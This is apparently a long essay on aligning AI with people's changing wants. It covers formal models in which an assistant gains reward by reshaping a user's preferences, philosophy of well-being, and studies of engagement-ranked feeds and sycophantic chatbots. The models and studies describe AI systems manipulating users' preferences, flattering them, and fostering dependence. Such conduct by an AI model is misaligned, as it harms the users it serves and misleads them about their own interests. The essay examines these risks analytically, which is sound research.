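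$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

So what the AI does now can affect both her next situation and her next standard. The AI *influences* her if her standards are likely to develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by every standard she could come to have.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, because the first gain cancels the loss and the second makes the total positive.

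### Two months with Ruth

Suppose Ruth's video app adds an assistant. She now wishes she cared less about cooking videos and more about her accounts. The assistant can leave her alone for two months, or it can spend the first month telling her that she has earned her evenings and that people who work at night are dull. If it tells her these things, by the start of the second month she no longer wishes she liked work more, and she is glad to be someone who loves the videos.

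Each standard gives each month a score out of ten:

| Standard | Leave her alone | Reshape her |
|---|---|---|
| The one Ruth has now | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| The one she would have after reshaping | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

By each standard, the best option is the one that produces that standard, so what the assistant should do depends on which standard its designers tell it to use. If it leaves her alone, she keeps her present standard throughout, so that option scores 10 under every rule below.

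| Rule | Leave her alone | Reshape her | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial standard judges both months | 10 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| Her final standard judges both months | 10 | 18 | Reshape her |
| Average her initial and final standards | 10 | (4 + 18) ÷ 2 = 11 | Reshape her |
| Judge each month by the standard she has then | 10 | 4 + 10 = 14 | Reshape her |

The assistant can affect one of the numbers in the average, so averaging is a less fair compromise than it looks. If the reshaped Ruth were a little less keen and scored the two months at 15, the average would be 9.5, and under this rule the assistant should leave her alone. An assistant that can make her keener therefore has a reason to do so.

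The initial standard seems to protect Ruth, but only because of the details of the example. Suppose instead that she wants to want late nights, as she did at the start, and the assistant spends a month talking honestly with her about her blood pressure and her children, until she is glad to be someone who goes to bed at eleven. Her two standards could give the same scores as before. Under the initial standard, the assistant should again have left her alone, but this time she would have kept losing sleep.

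Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed so that the influence seems welcome while the mathematics stays the same. They conclude that the right rule may sometimes be impossible to identify from the structure of a person's changing standards. Ruth's two stories differ in what happens to her health and her family, and neither of her standards has to give much weight to those outcomes.

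### Eight rules and their costs

They compared eight rules that a designer might use.

| Rule | Which standard counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The one she starts with | It can hold her to views she would have had good reason to give up |
| Final | The one she ends with | It rewards any change that makes her easier to please |
| Real-time | The one she has at each moment | It rewards changes that pay off later |
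| Short-sighted | Her present one, looking one step ahead | It can still reward influence, and it makes the AI less capable |
| Natural shifts | The ones she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still push her away from them |
| Constrained | The one she has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her standards develop | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
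| Privileged | One that the designers pick as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unanimous | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as doing nothing | One dissenting standard can block a change |

Each rule either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the unanimous rule, would stop the video app from reshaping Ruth, because by her present standard reshaping scores 4 and being left alone scores 10. It would also stop the honest conversations about sleep. Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as an example of a privileged standard.

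Even the initial rule can reward an AI for changing someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to write. Derek would then find that he hated a poet's life, but the AI would keep him at it because it serves his original ambition. He would be miserable because of a want that he had endorsed and that nobody had tampered with.

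For the real-time rule, they also prove a general result about simple cases with two possible standards, where a person can't return to the first after moving to the second. If her average score after the change would be higher than any she could give without it, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change her. A change that lowered the total score by 100 points at once and then added one point a day would make up the loss in a hundred days. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, raises today's score but loses the user's trust later, so only an AI that plans further ahead would avoid it.

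Real training methods roughly resemble some of these rules. Feeds that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time rule. Chatbots that learn from ratings people give after reading an answer come close to the final rule, which may help explain why they flatter users. How far such systems have changed what their users want is a separate empirical question.

The model captures second-order wants only indirectly, because a person in it can score what the AI does but not a change from one of her standards to another. Ruth's wish to become someone who likes work would appear only in how she rates the assistant's attempts to encourage it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate such changes explicitly. That would capture more of what Ruth wants, but the ratings would still come from a standard that the assistant can alter.

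This problem may not be hopeless. People help friends whose wants are changing, and mostly do it acceptably, without a theory of whether to serve the old wants or the new ones. But a friend usually isn't rewarded for making you easier to please, as an AI system may be, and often has some idea of what is good for you.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is implausible to stop AI from influencing what people want, and would limit the influence instead. They start from the claim that people's preferences are layered. Ruth has a short-term want to watch another video tonight. She also wants to finish the accounts as a means to promotion. Her want to be a hard worker belongs to the layer of identity. Kanwal and Tran also put Frankfurt's wants about which motives should govern what one does in that layer. Broad values, such as her family's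 security, lie beneath these layers.

The AI should aim at the person's "true experienced well-being", which on their account includes both satisfied preferences and objective flourishing. It can't observe this directly, so it has to estimate it from her behaviour, feedback and language. Five constraints limit what it may do in pursuit of the estimate:

- *Inner coherence*: it may not cause too much conflict between the layers.
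- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she must not regret too much of what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no AI or, in education, a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the AI may not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

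Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, though they come from the framework. Armstrong's method instead takes meta-preferences from what each user says about her own wants.

Reflective endorsement is the constraint closest to wanting to want. If τ is the whole course of events, θ<sub>T</sub> is the person's preferences at the end and ε is the amount of regret allowed, it requires

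$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

This is a final standard, so the video app could pass by reshaping Ruth so thoroughly that she looks back on the two months without regret. The app might also do well on inner coherence. Before, Ruth watched videos and wished she didn't like them so much. Afterwards that wish is gone, and if the app has also quietened her worries about her children, her layers agree better than they did. If the app changed her only partly, it would be more likely to fail both tests.

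The other constraints, mainly epistemic integrity, have to stop the app. Epistemic integrity forbids it from telling Ruth that five hours' sleep is plenty, but covers only factual mistakes. An app could still praise her taste, show her cheerful people who watch videos all evening, and never mention work, all without telling her anything false.

Bounded influence would catch a large change of this kind. But it measures how far Ruth's preferences move, not whether she is better off, so it treats learning to love videos and learning to love sleep alike if the distances are equal. It also adds up the distance over time. A shift of 2 that lasts ten months uses up as much of the budget as a shift of 20 that lasts one, so a small, permanent improvement eventually uses up more than a brief upheaval. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, which they describe as a limit on speed, but as written it caps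 how far her preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, so it would also block a slow change that was large in total.

Ruth wants to want late nights because her colleagues seem to. If they all use similar assistants, AI may have influenced her colleagues too, which makes it hard to establish the baseline of what she would have wanted without AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations, whose norms also shift between generations and when circumstances change.

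Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention works badly for addiction and discrimination, where leaving people alone preserves the harm. They also say that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. That is a large concession, and their target already depends on it. If objective flourishing is part of what the AI should promote, Ruth's final approval can't settle whether the AI has succeeded. The AI also can't simply learn about her flourishing from her behaviour, feedback and language, because after the video app has reshaped her, she watches more, gives it five stars and tells her friends she has never been happier.

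A defender could try to judge how people's desires change instead of what they come to want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral judgements over time. On its account, an AI should take account of a change if people's later views are better formed, but it might ignore the change if people used to weigh all the information and have since stopped. Such rules are well worth having because they can exclude lies, pressure and flattery without any theory of the good. But an honest assistant that was good at describing the satisfactions of accountancy could still lead Ruth to love late nights, and this new desire could be her own without being good for her.

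### Arneson's pill

The worry so far has been that an AI might change people to please them. Perhaps this would be harmless if more of their wants really were satisfied as a result.

In 2006, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would instantly change his tastes. He is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, but he would satisfy more of his desires over his whole life than he would without it.

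If his life would score 80 without the pill and 100 with it on a theory that adds up satisfied desires, that theory implies that the pill is good for him. He would also endorse having taken it. An objective list theorist can say that he would lose love, friendship and understanding. For a hedonist, whether the pill is good for him depends on how much he would enjoy the television.

If a friend swallowed the pill by accident, most people would surely be sorry for his sake. This counts against the reply that nobody can compare two lives with such different desires, because if nobody could, we should be neither glad nor sorry for him.

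Dorsey has tried to explain such reactions without an objective list. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, or take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks that taking the pill would be imprudent. On his view, a want can't count in favour of an act if she would have it only because of that act. Under the same rule, Arneson would have to ignore how much he would enjoy his new life.

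Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, replies with three cases:

- Faith takes no pill, but if she thought about the decision a little longer, she would come to prefer being a pilot. Dorsey's rule implies that she should stop thinking.
- A man called Riesen prefers a white house, but would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and would be happy for ever with either. Dorsey's rule tells him to pick white now, though it makes no difference to how well off he'll be.
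- Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay. Two drugs would cure him. One would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He should obviously take the first, but his only reason is a preference that the drug itself would create.

Heathwood concludes that changing your desires to fit the world is just as prudent as changing the world to fit your desires. He thinks Faith's case misleads us because we distrust mind-altering pills, because she has wanted to be an astronaut for so long, and because flying in space seems the greater achievement.

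Steven's case shows convincingly that the wants an act creates can sometimes count in its favour. But neither he nor Riesen gives up anything he cares deeply about, while Arneson gives up nearly everything. Distrust of pills and contempt for television may explain part of our reaction to Arneson's case. We can reduce the contempt by supposing that the pill gives him a passion for reading science instead, and we can give Sam and his friends pills too, so that nobody misses him. Many people might still think he had lost more than he gained.

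Another way to try to explain both reactions is to say that frustrating a want is bad for a person, but creating and satisfying a new one is not good for her. On this view, Steven should avoid the drug that would leave him longing for sunshine in Fargo. Arneson's new pleasures can't make up for losing Sam, provided that the wants he had before the pill still count once they are gone. A drawback of this view is that it implies nobody benefits just from coming to love something new.

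### Callard on aspiration

That drawback is serious, because people often work hard to come to love something new. Someone might take up classical music before she can hear much in it. Her desire to appreciate it may be so weak that she promises herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. Agnes Callard calls this work of acquiring a value *aspiration*. Her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) explains that such a person knows her present appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

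Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that endorsement can't produce a new value, because people can endorse something only on the basis of what they already value. A student who is bored by music may judge that, given her other values, she ought to care about it. That judgment changes her opinion about what she should value, but she may be as bored as before. Aspiration, the process of acquiring a new value, also differs from training oneself to serve an old one, such as joining a gym because one already cares about health.

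This leads to a dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the student's old ones, she is only working out who she already was. If it doesn't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard answers that the student's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. She understands that later self only dimly at first, but better as she goes on.

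An AI that held people to their initial standards would serve this student badly. It would judge each evening by her present tastes and play her something other than a symphony. A rule against influencing her at all would stop it from pointing out the theme that finally made a symphony interesting to her. Keeping people's wants fixed would protect Alice and Bob, but it would also prevent a good teacher from changing what a student enjoys.

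Callard's view differs from the final standard, which approved of the video app and would approve of Arneson's pill, because she says that parents, teachers and lovers can help an aspirant but can't do her part for her. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of her book, she rejects the idea that people transform themselves simply by deciding to be changed, after which the change happens without them. Taking a pill fits that idea, but learning to love music doesn't, because the student has to do the listening. An AI tutor could still help by choosing an easier piece or explaining what to listen for.

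This helps to show whether a change is a person's own, but less clearly whether it is good for her. Ruth could spend years teaching herself to love late nights by copying her colleagues, pushing through her tiredness and slowly learning to take pleasure in a perfect set of accounts. Afterwards, she would approve of the change, and she would have done the work herself.

Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values, which suggests a reply. Perhaps Ruth has learned something if midnight accountancy has a value she couldn't see before, and otherwise has merely grown attached to it. An assistant that helped her practise would have to judge which of these was happening. Her approval alone couldn't settle the question, whether she gave it before she started or after she finished.

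## Evidence from feeds and chatbots on choosing, endorsing and benefiting

Studies of social media feeds and chatbots provide some evidence on how often people approve of things that are bad for them. Researchers measure what people *choose*, such as which posts they click on and whether they follow a chatbot's advice; what they *approve of* when asked; and how they *fare* later in mood, health or relationships. Ruth's video app, for example, could record that she watched until 1 a.m., ask her at breakfast whether she wants more evenings like that, and check three months later how well she is sleeping.

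Evidence that people choose things they don't approve of would support serving the wants they endorse, but evidence that what they approve of doesn't make them better off later would count against relying on those wants. Comparing choices with later well-being can show that people choose badly, but not whether they would have done better by following the wants they endorse.

Approval can also mean several things. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up approves of it but has hardly reflected. Someone who says she would like to see fewer angry posts has reflected a little more, but may have no view on whether she wants to enjoy angry posts. Only that kind of view would be a second-order want, and researchers have rarely asked people about such wants.

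### Feeds and phones

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared choice with approval on Twitter. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting what each user would do, such as reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

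Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.8 large.) But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18, and those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed. What users chose therefore differed from what they approved of when the tweets were political, but the study gives little sign of a gap elsewhere.

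Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on approval. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger than the algorithm's and left readers happier. It also showed them fewer tweets from their political opponents and about as much hostility towards those opponents. Someone who thinks it is good for people to hear from the other side could say that users approved of a feed that was worse for them in this respect. But with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from opponents.

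The researchers could largely fix the problem by showing the less hostile tweet when a user liked two equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. This tie-break seems sensible, but it came from the researchers, not from anything the users had said they wanted.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song came closer to second-order wants in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them an app that let them set daily limits on their own future use of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, but over twelve weeks they used these apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group. The economists paid other participants to cut back for about three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes less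 per day while the payments lasted and 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks afterwards, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

Someone who sets a limit wants to stop herself from acting on a desire she expects to have, much like Ruth when she tells her assistant to lock the video app at eleven. People can set a limit without wanting to be rid of the desire, so limits are imperfect evidence of what people want to want, but they are better evidence than a click or a thumbs-up.

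Using these apps less also seems to be slightly good for people. In 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found that their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, reported by Allcott and colleagues in 2025, people who left Facebook for six weeks felt 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.04. Most participants would have stayed on the sites if nobody had paid them to leave, so these experiments compare what people choose with their later well-being. The effects are tiny, and the researchers did not select people who wanted to quit. Still, the results give no reason to think that people who want to use their phones less are wrong about what is good for them.

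### Flattery

Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* when it flatters people or agrees with them without good reason. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven language models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

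Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that flattered less. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another 804 people, who read about invented conflicts, showed the same pattern, with larger effects on their judgement.

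This is good evidence that people approve of advice that makes them more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends, but weaker evidence that they approve of advice that is bad for them. In the invented conflicts, Reddit readers had already decided that the person was in the wrong, so the flattery plausibly made participants' judgement worse. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was right, and the researchers didn't track what happened to participants' relationships afterwards. Refusing to apologise may have harmed some participants by ending a good friendship, or helped them by ending a bad one.

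People may also fail to notice when a chatbot is taking their side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post once as a close friend, once as a therapist and once with no assigned role. Two other language models scored nearly 9,000 replies for how far they soothed the writer, suggested another way of seeing the situation, or agreed with the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame. Replies in both roles were more soothing than those with no role. But the friend's replies agreed more and suggested fewer other perspectives, while the therapist's did the opposite.

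The researchers then showed posts and replies to 94 American adults, who rated the friend 2.87 for helpfulness on average and the therapist 2.78, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two clinically trained raters had both found that a reply sided with the writer in 30 cases, but a majority of the ordinary readers noticed this in only 18 of them. So a developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have little reason to prefer one style to the other, even if one did people more good over time.

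Chi and colleagues measured no later outcomes, so they did not show that either style does more good. They point out that agreement can be the right response when someone has been treated unfairly. The trained raters often disagreed about whether a reply took the writer's side. The readers were judging advice to strangers, and someone in distress might notice more or less than they did.

### Handing over one's judgement

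In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, studied people who let a chatbot think for them. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for those that might lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

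The study measured disempowerment against each user's own values, so it mostly concerns whether a person's judgements and actions are their own. By this standard, someone who sees her situation accurately and acts on her own harmful values is not disempowered. Ruth would not count as disempowered if she knew all about her blood pressure, valued late nights and had Claude plan more of them.

To find out whether users approved, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that a problem had actually occurred, the share was below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but above average if they seemed to have come to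 believe something false.

One explanation is that people object to being influenced once they notice it, but don't notice when they have acquired a false belief. However, the low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the software often recognised the first kind of case by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. People who rate conversations may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

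The regretful users had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some of them said "it wasn't me", much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict might. In about fifty other cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs and acted on them. According to the software's summary, the harms included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, and most of the users went on believing. They seem to have approved of conversations that left them worse off, which is the combination we are looking for. But fifty cases can't show how common this is, and some of these people might have come to the same beliefs without Claude. Their approval was also based on factual mistakes, so a defender of informed wants could say that correcting the mistakes would have changed their minds.

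Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which scores answers during training, would favour such conversations as users apparently do. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring replies. These weakened users' judgement about as often as replies picked at random would, so the scores neither reproduced the users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

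*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The researchers asked participants about their well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, and found no lasting benefit compared with casual conversation.

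This shows that people can readily act on advice without gaining from it, but not that the advice harmed them. Even excellent advice from one short conversation would rarely change someone's well-being two weeks later. People also follow advice for many reasons, so following it doesn't show that they endorsed it on reflection.

### Several weeks with a chatbot

Longer trials can show whether people's approval lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. A warm version might joke, describe its feelings and show interest in the person, while a cold one was formal and distant.

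In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between wanting and liking, as can happen in addiction, and report that four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

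Heathwood counts only wants for things that genuinely appeal to a person, so on this view satisfying people's wish for more conversations would have done them less good as the appeal faded. The comparison with addiction may be too strong. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. The warm versions were also still slightly more engaging than the cold ones at the end.

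Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closest to measuring choice, approval and later well-being together. They first asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But when 391 others discussed a problem with a chatbot, those given a flattering chatbot rated it higher on both kinds of support than those given a neutral one.

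In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

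The researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those who used a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in twelve sessions, including some topics on which flattery could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep. Participants who used the flattering version found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than those who used the neutral version. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the neutral version would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

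This suggests that a chatbot people approve of can make part of their lives slightly worse. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people who feel effortlessly understood by a chatbot come to expect more of their friends. The flattering version narrowed the gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by others, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect. But the researchers had labelled this measure of satisfaction exploratory, and they found no difference in participants' general mood or in the time they spent with others. They also used different people in the choice experiment and the three-week trial, so we can't tell whether those who would have picked the flattering chatbot were the ones it harmed.

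People's opinion of a chatbot can also change because they keep using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot every day for five days. Some used a version with access to their earlier conversations or to facts about them from a survey, while others used a version with neither. Repeated use did more than this personalization to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. A rating on the fifth day therefore partly reflects the previous four days of use, which is a practical problem for any AI that treats its users' approval as a fixed standard.

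The chatbots in these trials mostly offered company or advice. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes a programme meant to help people reflect on what they wanted from their careers. Over four days, young adults chose a goal, picked an obstacle to work on, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this with a GPT-4o chatbot, and others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. Of the 277 Americans who joined the larger of two studies, 224 finished.

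People in the chatbot group seemed to be deciding what they wanted. Their words sounded more certain by the end of a session, rising from an average of 4.11 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The programme was at least somewhat engaging for 91% of them and at least somewhat enjoyable for 75%. But they finished it slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than the people who had used the form. They also had a slightly weaker sense that their lives had purpose and meaning (a standardised coefficient of −0.08).

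Nepal and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts. The chatbot had instructions not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised people in about half of its turns. This praise did not predict worse outcomes, but frequent requests to settle on a goal or a step did. People who received more of these requests ended with more doubt, even after the researchers accounted for their initial doubt. When a person declined to choose, the chatbot almost always asked again, and just over half of those exchanges ended in a commitment, usually a weak one.

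The requests may not have caused the doubt, because the chatbot pressed hardest on people who were already struggling to decide. Doubt can also be good for someone about to commit to the wrong career, and the chatbot group became more flexible about their plans. The researchers report no matching ratings from the people who used the form, so we don't know which version people preferred. Still, the participants had spent four days thinking about their goals and had said what they wanted with some confidence. If a chatbot can get people to make such statements while they remain unsure, an AI that asks Ruth what she wants to want should be careful about how often it asks.

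### What the comparisons support

Set side by side, the studies look like this:

| Study | What people chose | What they approved of | How they fared later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | More time with Twitter's algorithm, in the company's own tests | The algorithm's tweets, slightly, but not its political ones | Not measured |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Song | Heavy phone use | Limits on their own use | Slightly better without Facebook or Instagram, in separate experiments |
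| Cheng and colleagues | More willing to return to a flattering chatbot | Flattering replies | Not measured, though they were less willing to repair a conflict |
| Chi and colleagues | Not measured | Friend and therapist about equally | Not measured |
| Sharma and colleagues | Not measured | Conversations that might weaken their judgement | Some reports of regret and harm |
| Luettgau and colleagues | To follow the advice | Not compared | No lasting gain |
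| Kirk and colleagues | Showed growing attachment to a warm chatbot | The warm chatbot, but less over time | No discernible benefit |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A flattering chatbot, in a separate experiment | The flattering chatbot | Less satisfied with other people, but no difference in mood |
| Nepal and colleagues | Not measured | The activities with the chatbot | Slightly less sense of purpose than people who used a form |

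Evidence that people choose things they don't approve of supports aligning AI to the wants they endorse. People set limits on phone use that they would otherwise continue, and they don't want the political tweets that an algorithm predicts they will engage with. An AI that learned only from their behaviour would be wrong about what they want in both cases.

Far fewer studies compare approval with later well-being. Sharma and colleagues found some cases of users approving of conversations and coming to harm. A randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a small loss on one measure. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked and missed a chatbot that did them no noticeable good, and Nepal and colleagues found that an activity most people enjoyed did slightly less good than filling in a form. These results are reasons to worry, but in almost every case the approval was a quick rating given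 during or soon after a conversation.

A defender of endorsed wants can accept all of this evidence, because she never claimed that a thumbs-up shows what someone wants on reflection. She could also use some of it to support her view. People told Ibrahim and colleagues in advance that they would rather get emotional support from friends and family than from an AI. In the three-week trial, people who got that kind of support from a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their friends and family. The more considered preference seems to have been the better guide. Similarly, people who want to spend less time on Facebook seem to be right that it would do them some good.

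The main evidence against trusting considered wants comes from studies outside AI research, in which people chose work over pleasure and later regretted it. None of the studies of feeds and chatbots measured how people fared after getting what they said they wanted to want, so they don't show whether someone like Ruth would be better off with an assistant that helped her want late nights.

One reason for the gap is that such research is slow. *Position* points out that developers can collect ratings of single answers cheaply and in huge numbers, while the effects on someone's life are delayed, hard to observe and difficult to trace to any one answer. It suggests measuring regret, progress towards goals, self-control, relationships and the accuracy of people's beliefs. Regret is the least useful of these for our question because it is disapproval after the fact, and someone whose endorsed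 want is bad for her may never regret following it.

### A direct test

To test endorsed wants directly, researchers could recruit people who say they wish they had different wants, such as wanting to work more, eat less or spend more evenings at home. Before anyone used an assistant, the researchers would record how these people actually spent their time, what they wished they wanted and how strongly they wished it. They would then assign each person at random to one of three assistants:

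- One serves her choices, for instance by queuing the next video.
- Another serves the want she endorsed at the start, by locking the video app and opening the accounts.
- The third tells her the relevant facts, such as the likely effects of lost sleep, asks her again what she wants to want, and serves the answer.

The assistants should help with practical tasks and avoid persuasion, though the third would also give facts. Persuasion might change what people approve of and make the final ratings hard to interpret. The researchers would ask people about their approval throughout, and measure their well-being after a month, six months and a year.

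The important comparison is between people who began with the same second-order want. Suppose a thousand participants wish they wanted to work longer hours. One group has assistants that help them fulfil that wish, a second has assistants that serve their choices, and a third hears the relevant facts. If, a year later, the first group were sleeping worse, feeling worse and seeing less of their friends than the second, but were still glad of the help, they would have endorsed something that made them worse off. If people in the third group changed their minds after hearing the facts and fared better, that would support aligning AI to informed wants.

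An average across all the participants could hide the answer. Suppose that serving endorsed wants raises well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for 80% of people, whose second-order wants are sensible, and lowers it by 0.6 for the other 20%. The average effect is

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times (-0.6) = +0.12$$

Endorsed wants could be a good guide on average and still harm some people, whom the researchers would miss if they looked only at the average. So they would have to say in advance which wants they suspected of being harmful, for example when people who already work long hours want more restraint.

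The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. A difference of 0.2, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, requires about 400. A difference of 0.1 requires about 1,600, and if it affects only a fifth of participants, each group needs about 8,000 people to include enough of them. Such a trial would be expensive but possible, since the 2025 experiment on leaving Facebook and Instagram had more than 30,000 participants.

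For ethical reasons, the researchers would have to exclude some people whose cases matter, such as those with anorexia, and stop helping participants pursue a want if their health was clearly getting worse. The trial would then miss some of the most harmful second-order wants and probably make endorsed wants look safer than they are.

They would also have to decide what counts as faring well. A hedonist would ask people about their mood at random moments of the day. A desire theorist would ask how many of their desires were satisfied, including any they had lost since the trial began. A list theorist would look at their health, knowledge and friendships, perhaps by asking their friends. If Ruth did worse on all of these measures, nearly everyone could agree that the assistant had harmed her. But she might end the year cheerful, promoted and satisfied, with higher blood pressure and fewer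 friends, and we could not learn from a larger trial whether that was good for her.

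## Aiming AI at well-being instead of wants

Ruth's assistant has to act before philosophers decide whether she is better off being cheerful and promoted but having fewer friends. Some researchers would aim it at her well-being and treat her wants mainly as evidence of what is good for her. Others would hold it to the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, or let it serve her wants within fixed limits.

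To compare these proposals, suppose Ruth asks the assistant to help her give up all rest except a little sleep. She wants to work through every evening, weekend and holiday, and to stop missing the time off. She has wanted this for months and knows what it may do to her health. An assistant that served the wants she endorses would start helping her right away.

### Choosing a measure, a time horizon and a role

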